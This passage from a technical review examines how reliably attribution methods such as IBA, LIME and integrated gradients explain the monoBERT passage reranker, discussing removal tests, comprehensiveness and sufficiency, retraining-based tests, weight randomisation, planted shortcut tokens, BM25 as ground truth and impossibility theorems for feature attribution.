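It is less clear whether IBA's attributions contain more than a list of the query's words. Judging by the study's other figures, the inputs were about 85 tokens long, so the first step deletes about nine tokens, roughly the length of the average query (9.2 tokens). If IBA ranks query tokens highest, this step could remove most of the query, whereas random deletion would remove about one query token. Jiang and colleagues hint at this when they say that they examined the top 20 tokens elsewhere in the study so that they could also see passage tokens. The study lacks a baseline that deletes the query's words or the words with the highest BM25 weights, either of which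 would have been useful.

The average also doesn't show how much the drop varies between passages. MonoBERT's scores are mostly close to 0 or 1, so a mean drop of 0.565 may mean that about 60% of the passages fell from near 1 to near 0 while the rest hardly changed. For the passages that hardly changed, the map may have missed the tokens that mattered, or the remaining text may have contained enough evidence to keep the score high.

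### Why LIME did worse than chance

Jiang and colleagues suggest that LIME's high memory use may have hurt its results. In their earlier classification experiments, they could fit only 100 shortened copies of each text on their graphics cards, and they don't give the number for the reranker. If it was again 100, LIME had to estimate about 85 coefficients from 100 observations, compared with the 2,000 observations EXS used.

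But too few samples would only make LIME's ordering noisy, and a completely noisy ordering should do as well as random deletion. With 6,980 queries, the standard error of each average is roughly 0.006 at most, so chance doesn't explain the gap between 0.043 and 0.135. Something must have made LIME rank the important tokens too low. Perhaps LIME explained only the passage and never deleted a query token, or perhaps the tokens were sorted incorrectly. The study doesn't give enough detail to tell.

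On other tasks, LIME beats random deletion. The classification experiments used the same test on BERT-base, with these drops after the first 11%:

| Task | IBA | Integrated gradients | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.229 | 0.090 | 0.038 | 0.011 |
| News topics (AG News) | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.008 |
| Entailment (MNLI, matched) | 0.374 | 0.226 | 0.244 | 0.106 |
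| Entailment (MNLI, mismatched) | 0.367 | 0.233 | 0.260 | 0.106 |
| Entailment (RTE) | 0.059 | 0.043 | 0.014 | 0.012 |

In *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, deleting the tokens LIME highlighted caused a larger drop than deleting random tokens on all seven datasets. On FEVER, where a model checks a claim against a text, the average drop was 0.212 for LIME and 0.034 for random deletion. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) generally allowed each method 1,000 passes through the model. LIME then caused larger drops than integrated gradients on all five datasets in the main results, the opposite of the order on monoBERT.

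LIME's last place on monoBERT is therefore poor evidence against LIME. Integrated gradients may also have had too little computation. In the classification experiments, it used only 10 steps and took 2 hours for 25,000 texts. IBA took 10 hours, enough time for about 50 steps of integrated gradients. If Jiang and colleagues kept these settings for the reranker, giving integrated gradients as much time as IBA might reduce IBA's lead of 0.30.

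### The choice of layer 16

Jiang and colleagues tried IBA's bottleneck after each of monoBERT's 24 layers and chose layer 16 for their later analyses because it did best on this removal test. This gave IBA another advantage, since they report no comparable search over settings for integrated gradients or LIME.

Luck in choosing the layer can't explain much of the lead. If the study compared the layers on all 6,980 queries, picking the best of 24 equally good layers would inflate the result by only about 0.01. The best layer may differ on other data, though. In the classification experiments, Jiang and colleagues compared layers on 1,000 film reviews and used layer 9 for most of the datasets. With that layer, IBA did best on both MNLI sets but worse than LIME and integrated gradients on AG News.

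The test is also weak evidence for Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that middle layers are the most informative. [CLS] and [SEP] are never deleted, so a layer whose information has moved into [CLS] scores poorly however informative it is. They attribute layer 24's poor result to this. The same problem probably affects the layers just before layer 24, since Jiang and colleagues found that [CLS] gathers evidence from layer 16 onwards.

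### Deleting the lowest attributions first

Jiang and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, using relevant passages that monoBERT had ranked first. They deleted tokens in order of attribution, lowest first, until the passage's score fell below that of the second passage. This took an average of 18.5 deletions (22.5% of tokens) when they deleted only passage tokens, and 8.9 (10.4%) when they could also delete query tokens.

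These figures show some redundancy in the top passages, but they are weak evidence for IBA because the study doesn't report how many randomly chosen tokens could be removed before a passage lost first place. They also depend on the score gap between the first and second passages, since a passage that leads by 0.001 may lose its place after one deletion even if the attribution map is perfect.

Comparing the two figures gives some evidence against the maps. When query tokens are included, the tokens with the lowest attributions are chosen from a larger pool, so the first nine deleted have attributions no higher than the first nine deleted from the passage alone. If the attributions were right, deleting these nine should do no more harm than deleting the nine passage tokens. Instead, the passage loses first place after about half as many deletions, so IBA must have given some query tokens attributions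 that were too low for their effect.

One likely reason is that a query word's information may have moved to other positions by layer 16, leaving the word's own position with a low attribution. The comparison may also have been unfair, because Jiang and colleagues changed only the top passage's input, so the second passage apparently kept the full query.

Rankings are less robust when every passage loses tokens. When Jiang and colleagues kept 90% of the tokens in all passages, the mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.411 to 0.311 on average, and to 0.392 at best, depending on which tokens they deleted. Even if one passage can lose a fifth of its tokens while its rivals stay intact, the ranking can still get worse when every passage loses a tenth.

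### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The two directions of deletion correspond to two standard measures, which DeYoung and colleagues defined for classifiers. Let *m*(*x*) be the model's probability for its predicted class on input *x*, and let *r* be the tokens that an explanation selects. Then

comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone)

High comprehensiveness means that removing the selected tokens weakens the prediction. Low sufficiency is better because it means the selected tokens preserve the prediction on their own. For methods that score every token, DeYoung and colleagues select the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the results.

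For a reranker, one would keep the query and apply both measures to the passage. Take the passage on boiling eggs with a score of 0.97, and suppose the reranker returns these scores:

| Share of passage tokens selected (invented figures) | Score without them | Score with only them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 5% | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 20% | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.96 |

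The drops in the middle column are 0.02, 0.12, 0.37, 0.67 and 0.92, so comprehensiveness is 0.42. The last column gives a sufficiency of 0.45. (The published formula adds a term for selecting no tokens and divides by six.)

Keeping the query also prevents an explanation from outscoring others just by highlighting query tokens. Hase and colleagues never delete query tokens in their question-answering and fact-checking data, because the query specifies what to find in the document. But the measures then can't test the attributions of query tokens.

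Sufficiency works badly for passages that the reranker rejects. If a passage scores 0.03, the predicted class is "not relevant", with probability 0.97. Almost any few words from the passage are also irrelevant to the query, so almost any selection looks sufficient. Comprehensiveness has the opposite problem, because deleting words rarely makes an irrelevant passage look relevant, although deleting a word like "ostrich" could.

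The two measures can also disagree when a passage repeats information. If a passage contains both "seven minutes" and "7 min" and IBA's mask keeps only the first, that phrase may be sufficient. But deleting it has no effect because the reranker can still use the second, so the same map gets a comprehensiveness of zero.

### Broken text

Deleting the highlighted tokens produces inputs such as "boil the for seven", which the reranker hardly ever saw in training. Its score may fall because the passage lost evidence or because the reranker handles such text badly.

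Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how much accuracy an image classifier can lose because altered pictures differ from its training data. Their ResNet-50 classifier was 76.68% accurate on intact pictures, but only 0.5% accurate after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant colour. A new network trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the pictures was still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

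Hase and colleagues reply that when one explains a particular trained model, there is no ambiguity about the cause of a drop, because removing the tokens changed that model's prediction. Training on such inputs would produce a different model. They object to these inputs because explanations then depend on arbitrary details of training, which people don't expect. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then explains its predictions by replacing each word with [MASK], BERT's token for a hidden word. The classifier never saw [MASK] during that training, so its output there depends largely on its random starting weights and on settings such as the learning rate. Every attribution is a comparison with that output, so it depends on them too.

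For monoBERT, the result depends heavily on how tokens are removed. With all query and passage tokens deleted, the average probability of relevance is at most 0.08, by the calculation above. When Vast and colleagues (2024) replaced everything with [PAD], it was about 0.61. Both studies used BERT-large rerankers trained on MS MARCO, though perhaps not the same copy. The [PAD] input is therefore scored as slightly relevant and the deleted input as irrelevant, although neither contains any evidence.

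Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing tokens by taking out the same random tokens each time and measuring accuracy. Hiding tokens from attention and replacing them with [MASK] lowered accuracy the least. With BERT on short film reviews, replacing tokens with zero vectors lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using [MASK]. Deleting tokens, as Jiang and colleagues did, lowered the accuracy of RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, by up to 4.72 points more than hiding them from attention.

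Deleting a token also moves every later token towards the start of the text, which changes their position vectors. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) avoids this in its tests of language models by changing the attention mask so that no position can attend to the removed token, while the other tokens keep their places. This would also work on monoBERT without retraining. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many implementations replace tokens with a baseline token for similar reasons. For a reranker, however, the choice between [PAD] and [MASK] would need its own check.

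### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining as the solution. Remove and retrain (ROAR) computes an attribution map for every training and test input, removes each input's highest-ranked features, trains a new model from scratch on the modified data, and measures its accuracy. If the attribution method is good, accuracy should fall sharply, because the removed features contained information the new model needed. On three image datasets, plain gradients and integrated gradients did no better than random removal, while two methods that combine many noisy gradient maps did much better.

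An experiment on artificial data, in which only 4 of 16 features carry information about the label, supports retraining the model after removing features. A linear model was fitted to the data, and the features were ranked in exactly the wrong order, with the 12 useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as those 12 were removed, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all 12, or 75% of the features, were gone.

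But the original linear model does use those 12 features. All 16 features share a common noise term, and the least-squares fit generally gives the 12 non-zero weights to subtract this noise from the other 4. Removing the 12 disrupts that model's calculation, but a retrained model can cancel the noise using the 4 informative features alone. The fast drop without retraining therefore correctly reflects the original model's use of the 12 features, even though retraining correctly shows that the task doesn't need them.

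*GANMEX* (2020) also argues, for images, that ROAR measures a series of new models and so mainly indicates whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. This is a serious limitation for rerankers. If monoBERT relied on "boil" and "egg" near the start of the passage and a map showed this correctly, a reranker retrained without those words could learn to use "seven minutes" instead and lose no accuracy, which would make the correct map look worthless.

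ROAR has other biases. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the positions of the missing pixels give the retrained model a cue. IBA could make this leak worse. It fits its masks to the label, so the gaps in relevant passages might differ systematically from those in irrelevant ones. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds a persistent bias related to how blurry the attribution maps are.

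ROAR also requires a lot of computation. Computing attributions for one relevant and one irrelevant passage per MS MARCO training query would take about 17 days at IBA's speed on BERT-base, before any retraining. Hooker and colleagues trained five models for every combination of method and removal level. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports that ROAR gave the same overall ranking of methods for language models as the paper's other tests, but it omits the numerical results.

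### Training a model to expect gaps

Hase and colleagues instead train the model once on both intact and damaged text. Each training batch contains every input twice, the second time with only a random 5% to 50% of its tokens left. This lowered accuracy on intact text by an average of 0.7 points and raised it on damaged text by up to 22.9 points. Researchers can then run removal tests on the model without retraining it.

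Comprehensiveness changed considerably. The table shows results, in percentage points, for the four datasets in the main results that pair a query with a document, since these are the closest to reranking.

| Dataset | LIME, ordinary model | LIME, model trained with gaps | Integrated gradients, ordinary model | Integrated gradients, model trained with gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 52.0 | 36.3 | 16.8 | 12.2 |
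| Evidence Inference | 47.6 | 34.0 | 26.5 | 20.9 |
| FEVER | 33.9 | 22.1 | 17.8 | 13.7 |
| MultiRC | 39.8 | 28.6 | 15.5 | 11.8 |

Between 21% and 35% of the measured effect disappeared, but LIME stayed ahead of integrated gradients in every case. If monoBERT behaved similarly, IBA's drop of 0.565 would shrink to about 0.4, still well above the 0.135 for random deletion. Unnatural inputs seem to distort the size of the effects more than the order of the methods, at least in these cases.

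This solution suits someone who is about to train a reranker. Its results may not apply to the existing monoBERT, because a version trained with gaps is a different model and may rely on different words.

Training with gaps also leaves the test circular. LIME learns from shortened texts, and the removal test scores methods on shortened texts, which gives LIME an advantage. Hase and colleagues took this further with a search procedure that tries many selections of tokens and keeps whichever changes the model's output most. It had the best result in 9 of 10 comparisons of comprehensiveness. It beat LIME by up to 20.8 points. On sufficiency, even trying random selections and keeping the best beat LIME in 9 of 10 comparisons.

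A selection found this way does have the effect that the test measures, but the effect may be an artifact of how the model responds to fragments. On Evidence Inference, the search found selections that made the ordinary models about 21 points more confident than the full document did. It would be odd to say that such a fragment fully explains the original, less confident prediction.

### Comparing one model with another

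IBA's first-step drop was 0.565 on monoBERT and 0.229 on the film-review classifier. The larger drop on monoBERT doesn't mean that IBA is more faithful to the reranker, because models differ in how far any deletion can lower their output.

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, demonstrate this with two linear models of four features, each 1 if present. One gives them weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, the other 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Both models output 1 for the full input, and the weights are the correct attributions. Removing features from the highest weight down gives average drops of

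(0.4 + 0.7 + 0.9 + 1.0) / 4 = 0.75

(0.7 + 0.9 + 1.0 + 1.0) / 4 = 0.90

Both explanations are perfect, but the second gets a higher comprehensiveness score because its model relies mainly on one feature. Redundancy between features affects the score even more. If a model needs only one of two features for 0.7 of its output and only one of two others for the remaining 0.3, no ordering of the features can score above 0.6. If it needs both features in each pair, the best possible score is 0.925.

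In the classification study, the rescaling used by Jiang and colleagues fixes only the start and end of the curve, so it does not make results easy to compare across models, contrary to their claim. Both linear models already start at 1 and end at 0, so the formula would leave them at 0.75 and 0.90. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) also rescales between the intact and fully damaged inputs, so its curves have the same limitation.

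Edin and colleagues instead search for the orderings with the largest and smallest average drops, and report where a method falls between the two:

$$\frac{\text{method's drop}-\text{smallest drop}}{\text{largest drop}-\text{smallest drop}}$$

Trying every ordering is possible only for very short texts. For longer texts, a beam search builds the orderings token by token and keeps the best few at each step. This took about a minute on a fast graphics card for a 100-token text and BERT-base. News-topic models needed 200 times as many candidate orderings for stable limits.

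Normalisation often changed which models' explanations appeared most faithful, but it hardly changed the ranking of methods within a model. For comprehensiveness, the correlation between rankings before and after normalisation was 0.81 to 0.99 for methods, but as low as 0.25 for models. IBA would therefore probably still lead on monoBERT after normalisation, but comparing how easily different rerankers can be explained requires the normalised scores.

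A similar problem arises when tests partially remove each token according to its attribution instead of deleting a fixed share of the tokens. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that such tests can penalise attribution methods unfairly because the methods' maps remove different amounts of information, and it corrects for the expected information loss. Jiang and colleagues avoid the most obvious form of this problem by deleting 11% of the tokens for every method.

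### From a lower score to a lower rank

When scores are close to 1, the removal test is a poor guide to changes in the order users see, because it measures probability. A deletion that lowers the logit from 8 to 4 lowers the probability by less than 0.02, but the passage could fall behind every other passage with a logit between those values. In the invented list A, a drop of 0.04 was enough to move the passage out of first place, so LIME's average drop of 0.043 may not be negligible.

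Jiang and colleagues' experiments with sentence order suggest that this happens in practice. Swapping the first two sentences of a passage lowered the average probability of relevance only from 0.939 to 0.920, but it lowered MRR@10 from 0.403 to 0.352, a loss of about 13%. The probabilities come from 1,000 relevant query–passage pairs and the MRR@10 figures from 105 queries, so they don't show exactly how much MRR@10 falls for a given drop in probability.

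A test of rank would delete the highlighted tokens from one passage, rerank the candidates using its new score, and compare how many places it falls with how many it falls after randomly deleting the same number of tokens. If the deleted tokens are in the query, the test would have to delete them from every candidate's input. Otherwise, the passage could fall only because it was scored against a shortened query while the other candidates were scored against the full one.

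## Tests in which the right answer is known

Removal tests can rank attribution methods, but nobody knows what the correct attribution map for a monoBERT score looks like. Researchers can therefore set up cases in which they know at least part of the answer. They can erase what the model has learned, plant a rule for it to learn, explain a formula instead of a network, or use texts in which people have marked the relevant parts. Only one of the main experiments of these kinds evaluated passage rerankers, and it compared the rerankers with each other, not the attribution methods. The rest used document rankers, image networks, text classifiers and tables of numbers.

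### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of image networks with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the attribution maps at each stage. A network with random weights has lost everything it learned, so a map that stays the same can't explain what it learned. In a second test, they trained networks to memorise more than 95% of a set of shuffled labels, then compared the maps with those from networks trained on the true labels.

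Plain gradient maps changed substantially in both tests. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients, did not change when the weights were randomised. They look much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines the objects in a picture without any trained model. The counterpart for rerankers would be a program that colours every word shared by the query and the passage. Its map for the query "ph of water" would look sensible but would be the same for every reranker.

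For integrated gradients, the result depended on whether the sign of the scores counted. When it did, the correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but with absolute values it stayed high, and the shape of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues attribute this to the method multiplying the gradients by the input, which doesn't depend on the weights. On monoBERT, the multiplier is the difference between a token's vector and the neutral one, usually that of [PAD]. A token whose vector is far from [PAD]'s could therefore get a large positive or negative score whatever the later layers do, so a map that hides the signs could be misleading.

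In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) tested methods that pass relevance back through the network by special rules, and most failed in the same way, including common versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. Several of these rules pass back only positive shares, so the map is computed by multiplying matrices that have no negative entries. Suppose each layer has two units and passes 60% of a unit's relevance to the unit below it and 40% to the other. If all the relevance starts on one output unit, the split is 60:40 after one layer, 52:48 after two and 50.4:49.6 after three. Starting from the other unit gives nearly the same result, so the later layers, including the one that makes the decision, hardly affect the map. On one image network, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical for the same picture.

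Plain gradients don't have this problem, and neither does DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative relevance mix. The proof covers simpler networks than BERT, but anyone using a positive-only rule on a cross-encoder should run the check first.

For bottleneck methods, Zhang and colleagues ran the check on InputIBA with 1,000 images, and the similarity between the old and new maps fell rapidly to zero. They tested an image network, not a text model.

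Part of the result of randomising monoBERT's weights follows from its architecture. The attention weights in a layer do not depend on the learned weights of later layers. Randomising the final layer, which turns [CLS] into a score, would therefore ruin the ranking but leave every attention map unchanged. IBA at layer 16 would fail in a similar way if β were so small that the mask stayed open. Randomising layers 17 to 24 would reveal this failure and take little compute.

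Passing the check proves much less than failing it, because a program that colours words at random would pass. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the data, with guided backpropagation passing a modified version of the check on tasks built from pictures with several objects.

### Planting a shortcut

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, trained classifiers to rely on tokens that they had chosen themselves. They took datasets of film reviews and Wikipedia comments and enlarged each by 20% with copies of real texts. Into each copy they inserted invented tokens, and they set its label by one of three rules:

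- *Single token:* #0 means label 0 and #1 means label 1.
- *Token in context:* #0 or #1 sets the label only if another special token is also present.
- *Ordered pair:* both tokens are present, and whichever comes first sets the label.

They then checked that the model had learned the rule. On texts in which only the rule determined the label, BERT models trained on the enlarged data were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data were 50% accurate. The models trained on the enlarged data must therefore use the planted tokens, and a faithful map should rank those tokens highest. Precision is the share of the map's top one or two tokens that were planted. The table gives averages for BERT over the three datasets.

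| Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient vector | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| LIME, 100 altered copies | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Integrated gradients of the logit, from [MASK] | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients of the logit, from [PAD] | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients of the probability, from [PAD] | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.12 |

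The simplest method did best by a wide margin, although its attributions are unsigned, so it couldn't show that "ostrich" lowers a score. Integrated gradients did worst with [PAD] as the neutral input, and raising the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 barely helped. Zhan and colleagues and Vast and colleagues both used [PAD] this way on monoBERT. Their findings may still be right, but this result is a reason to repeat their experiments with [MASK].

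Even with 100 copies, LIME found most of the planted tokens, which is further evidence that a small sample alone did not cause its poor result in the removal test on monoBERT. (These copies replaced words with the token for unknown words. Deleting the words gave lower precision on average.)

Success on one model doesn't carry over to another. On an LSTM, gradient length identified only about half of the planted tokens under the two-token rules. To learn which method suits a reranker, someone would have to plant a shortcut in one. The obvious rule would be that an invented token makes a passage relevant only if the token also appears in the query. A faithful map should then rank both copies of the token highest.

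This would be an especially useful test of IBA, which Bastings and colleagues did not include. If information from a planted token has moved to its neighbours by layer 16, IBA will highlight the neighbours, and the precision would show how often that happens. But the planted rules are always right, which is rarely true of real cues, so a method that finds the planted token could still miss the weaker cues that monoBERT combines.

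### Explaining BM25

With BM25 there is no need to plant anything, because the formula gives each word's exact contribution. Take the query "alkaline water" and a passage of average length that contains each word once. Suppose "alkaline" occurs in 21,800 of the 8.8 million passages and "water" in 1,050,000. Their rarity weights are

ln(8,778,200.5 / 21,800.5) ≈ 6.0

ln(7,750,000.5 / 1,050,000.5) ≈ 2.0

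The repetition factor is 1 for both words, so the score is 6 + 2 = 8 and the contributions stand at 3 to 1. The passage also contains "neutral", which isn't in the query. Here are five maps that a method might produce:

| Map | "alkaline" | "water" | "neutral" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 0 | Correct |
| B | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | Correct shares on another scale |
| C | 4 | 4 | 0 | Right words, wrong weights |
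| D | 2 | 6 | 0 | Wrong order |
| E | 5 | 2 | 1 | Credits a word that BM25 never counts |

Maps A, C, D and E add up to 8, so completeness doesn't distinguish them. A removal test that deletes the top two words gives the same result for all five maps. Map E may even look best to a reader, because "neutral" relates to the subject.

Even here, the exact answer depends on how one removes a word. Deleting "the" from a 56-word passage shortens it, and BM25 favours short passages. At *b* = 0.75, a common setting, the score rises from 8 to 8.06, which gives "the" a small negative attribution. Replacing "the" with a filler word keeps the length constant, so its attribution is zero. The effect is larger in LIME, which deletes many words at once. A copy with half the words but both query terms scores about 10.1. If the query's words are features too, exact Shapley values with filler words split each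 match equally, giving 3 to each "alkaline" and 1 to each "water", which keeps the ratio at 3 to 1.

The check works only for methods that need only scores, such as LIME and Shapley values, because BM25 has no layers for a bottleneck and no gradients with respect to token vectors. One could train a network to imitate BM25, but the network might reach the same scores by different steps, and then the BM25 formula would no longer give the correct attributions. The RankSHAP experiments included BM25, but they measured how well the attributions reproduced its ranking rather than whether they matched its term weights.

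### Texts with marked relevant parts

Pandian, Ganguly and MacAvaney (2024), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Neural Rankers*, evaluate rationales, the sentences or short runs of words that matter most to a ranker's score. For passages, they mask a few segments at a time, divide the relative change in score equally among them, and keep the segments with the highest totals. They define two measures:

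- *Mean rank correlation (MRC):* score each of the top passages again using only its rationales, and correlate the new order with the original one.
- *Mean explanation relevance (MER):* compare each rationale with the parts of the same document marked as relevant, take the highest cosine similarity, and average over rationales, documents and queries.

MRC tests faithfulness by applying the sufficiency measure to a ranking, so it has the same weakness with fragments of text. MER tests plausibility by rewarding rationales that match what people consider relevant. It can also rise for a reason unrelated to explanations, since rationales from a document with no relevant parts have nothing to match.

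The table covers the top ten results for 54 TREC queries. The MER figures are for full documents, because MS MARCO's passages have no marked parts. ColBERT encodes the query and the passage separately and then compares their token vectors, while MonoT5 and MonoElectra are cross-encoders.

| Ranker | MRC, one sentence | MRC, six runs of five words | MER, documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.400 | 0.303 | 0.202 |
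| ColBERT | 0.450 | 0.279 | 0.185 |
| MonoT5 | 0.348 | 0.184 | 0.204 |
| MonoElectra | 0.417 | 0.264 | 0.196 |

BM25's formula is fully known, yet rationales of up to 30 words per passage, more than half of an average passage, preserved its order with a correlation of only 0.30. The shortfall must come from how the rationales were chosen or from the effect of cutting the text. MonoElectra's 0.264 therefore doesn't show that it is much harder to explain than BM25. Pandian and colleagues take a higher MRC to mean more faithful explanations, which is fair for comparing methods on one ranker, but they used a single method throughout.

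The MER values are too close together to support firm conclusions, especially with so few queries and no error bars. TCT-ColBERT, which encodes each text as a single vector, has the highest value, 0.207. Pandian and colleagues infer that this ranker gives more weight to the relevant text, but that follows only if the rationales are faithful, which MER can't establish.

### Reconstructing an order from retrieval axioms

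Retrieval axioms are rules that a good ranking formula should obey. Under one of them, if two documents are equally long, the one that contains the query term more often should rank higher. In *Towards Axiomatic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models*, Völske, Bondarenko and colleagues (2021) applied 20 such rules to pairs of documents. For a given query, each rule either ranks one document above the other or gives no preference. They then trained a random forest (a collection of decision trees) to predict from these results which document a ranker had placed higher. Fidelity is the share of unseen pairs it predicted correctly, and guessing would give 0.5.

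Fidelity was 0.54 or higher for every ranker and setting, while for randomly shuffled rankings it stayed below 0.52. With one forest per query, fidelity on MS MARCO documents was 0.61 and 0.59 for two BERT-based rankers and 0.64 for BM25. On the news articles of Robust04, it was 0.75 for BM25 and between 0.67 and 0.72 for three older neural rankers.

BM25 uses only term frequency, term rarity and document length, all of which the axioms address, so a complete set of axioms should reproduce its order almost perfectly. The axioms failed to reproduce the order of more than a third of the pairs on MS MARCO, largely because of how they work in practice. For instance, the term-frequency axioms compare only documents whose lengths differ by at most 10%, which was true of about 7% of pairs on Robust04. The 39% of pairs that the axioms got wrong for a BERT ranker therefore don't measure how much of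 its behaviour lies beyond known retrieval principles.

In a further, more informative experiment, Völske and colleagues added the preferences of two classical formulas to the votes and tried to predict a third. Fidelity rose above 99% for the classical formulas but only moderately for the neural rankers. The forest can evidently reconstruct an order when it has the right information, and the neural rankers seem to use information that classical word counting doesn't supply.

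The forests also attributed rankings to factors that the formulas do not use. A rule that rewards query words for being close together was among the most important for explaining BM25, which ignores word positions. When score differences were large, rules about words similar in meaning were among the most important for PL2, another classical formula, which counts only exact matches. In both cases, the rules probably correlate with something the formula does use. If the same analysis finds that a BERT ranker depends on proximity or meaning, that finding could be wrong for the same reason.

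Fidelity also comes mostly from easy pairs, those whose scores are far apart. Völske and colleagues used all 190 pairs among the top 20 documents and about 5,000 others, which were 1% of the remaining pairs in the top 1,000. The axioms could hardly explain pairs with similar scores. For the query "piracy", fidelity was 0.82 for one neural ranker even though the axioms agreed poorly with its top ten, the part users see.

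### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on every attribution method that is both complete and linear, and more computation can't remove it. A method is complete if its attributions add up to a change in the model's output. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties. The theorem does not cover plain gradients, LIME, attention weights or IBA, which need not be complete.

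The theorem concerns someone who uses an attribution to infer how the output responds when one feature moves a little from its present value. It makes two assumptions:

1. The feature can take a range of values around the present one, and the neutral input, or some of the inputs used for comparison, lies outside the small neighbourhood in question.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

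When a user has to decide between two kinds of behaviour, such as rising and falling, the guaranteed rates of correct answers for the two kinds can't add up to more than 1 under these assumptions, and tossing a coin also achieves a total of 1.

An example with a single feature shows why. Suppose the feature's neutral value is 0 and its real value is 1. As the feature goes from 0 to 1, one model's output rises steadily from 0 to 0.9, while another's rises from 0 to 1.0 when the feature reaches 0.8 and then falls to 0.9. By completeness, the feature gets an attribution of 0.9 in both models, but increasing it slightly above 1 raises the first output and lowers the second. The gradient distinguishes the two models, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always can if the change is small enough.

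This is a worst case over all models in the class, so it doesn't prove that integrated gradients mislead on monoBERT. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on eight datasets of tables and images, none of them text, with ten trained networks for each. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables, but on images every method was close to guessing.

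Integrated gradients on monoBERT fit the first assumption, because token vectors vary continuously and [PAD] normally lies far from the real token. Shapley values based on deletion don't, since a word is either present or absent, but they can be misleading in a similar way. Let *a* and *b* again mark the presence of "seven minutes" and "7 min". The scores *a* + *b* − *ab* and (*a* + *b*)/2 both give each phrase a Shapley value of one half, but deleting one phrase leaves the first score at 1 and lowers the second to 0.5.

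Two other results concern correlated features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions if one group of features is correlated, and proposes scoring groups instead. The passage on eggs would then get one score for the two phrases together. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. Its proof relies on equally good models ranking the features differently, so it is more relevant to whether an explanation would survive retraining than to what one trained monoBERT computes.

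Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing an exact question and then querying the model directly, many times if necessary. This is often practical with a reranker. To find out whether "seven minutes" matters more than "boil" for a passage's rank, an engineer can replace each term separately with several neutral alternatives and rerank the list each time. Each replacement takes one more call to the model, or one per candidate if the change is in the query.

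## Which query and passage tokens rerankers rely on

Jiang and colleagues concluded from their IBA maps that monoBERT relies on words shared by the query and the passage, on related words, and on text near the start of the passage. Other researchers have tested the same claims without any attribution method, by deleting, adding or reordering text and rescoring it.

### Words that occur in both texts

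Jiang and colleagues took the top 50 passages for each of 105 queries, put the bottleneck after layer 16, and kept the 20 tokens with the highest attributions in each query–passage pair. They then measured the overlap between the selected query tokens *U* and the selected passage tokens *V* with the Jaccard index:

$$J=\frac{|U\cap V|}{|U\cup V|}$$

If the map selects "ph", "water" and "mean" in the query and "ph", "water", "acid" and "neutral" in the passage, the two sets share two of five distinct tokens, so *J* is 0.4.

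The average overlap across the 105 queries fell by roughly half between the first rank and the fiftieth. Spearman's correlation between rank and average overlap was −0.98, where −1 would mean a fall at every step. The correlation was −0.71 when Jiang and colleagues used all the query and passage tokens instead of only the selected ones. They conclude that monoBERT still relies on exact matching and that IBA identifies the tokens the model uses.

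The correlation of −0.98 is calculated from 50 averages, each over 105 queries, and averaging removes most of the variation between queries. If that variation is independent from query to query, a correlation of −0.98 between averages corresponds to only about −0.43 within a typical single query, and −0.71 corresponds to about −0.10. These figures are rough because they treat Spearman's correlation as an ordinary linear one. So for any one query, many lower-ranked passages probably have more overlap than higher-ranked ones.

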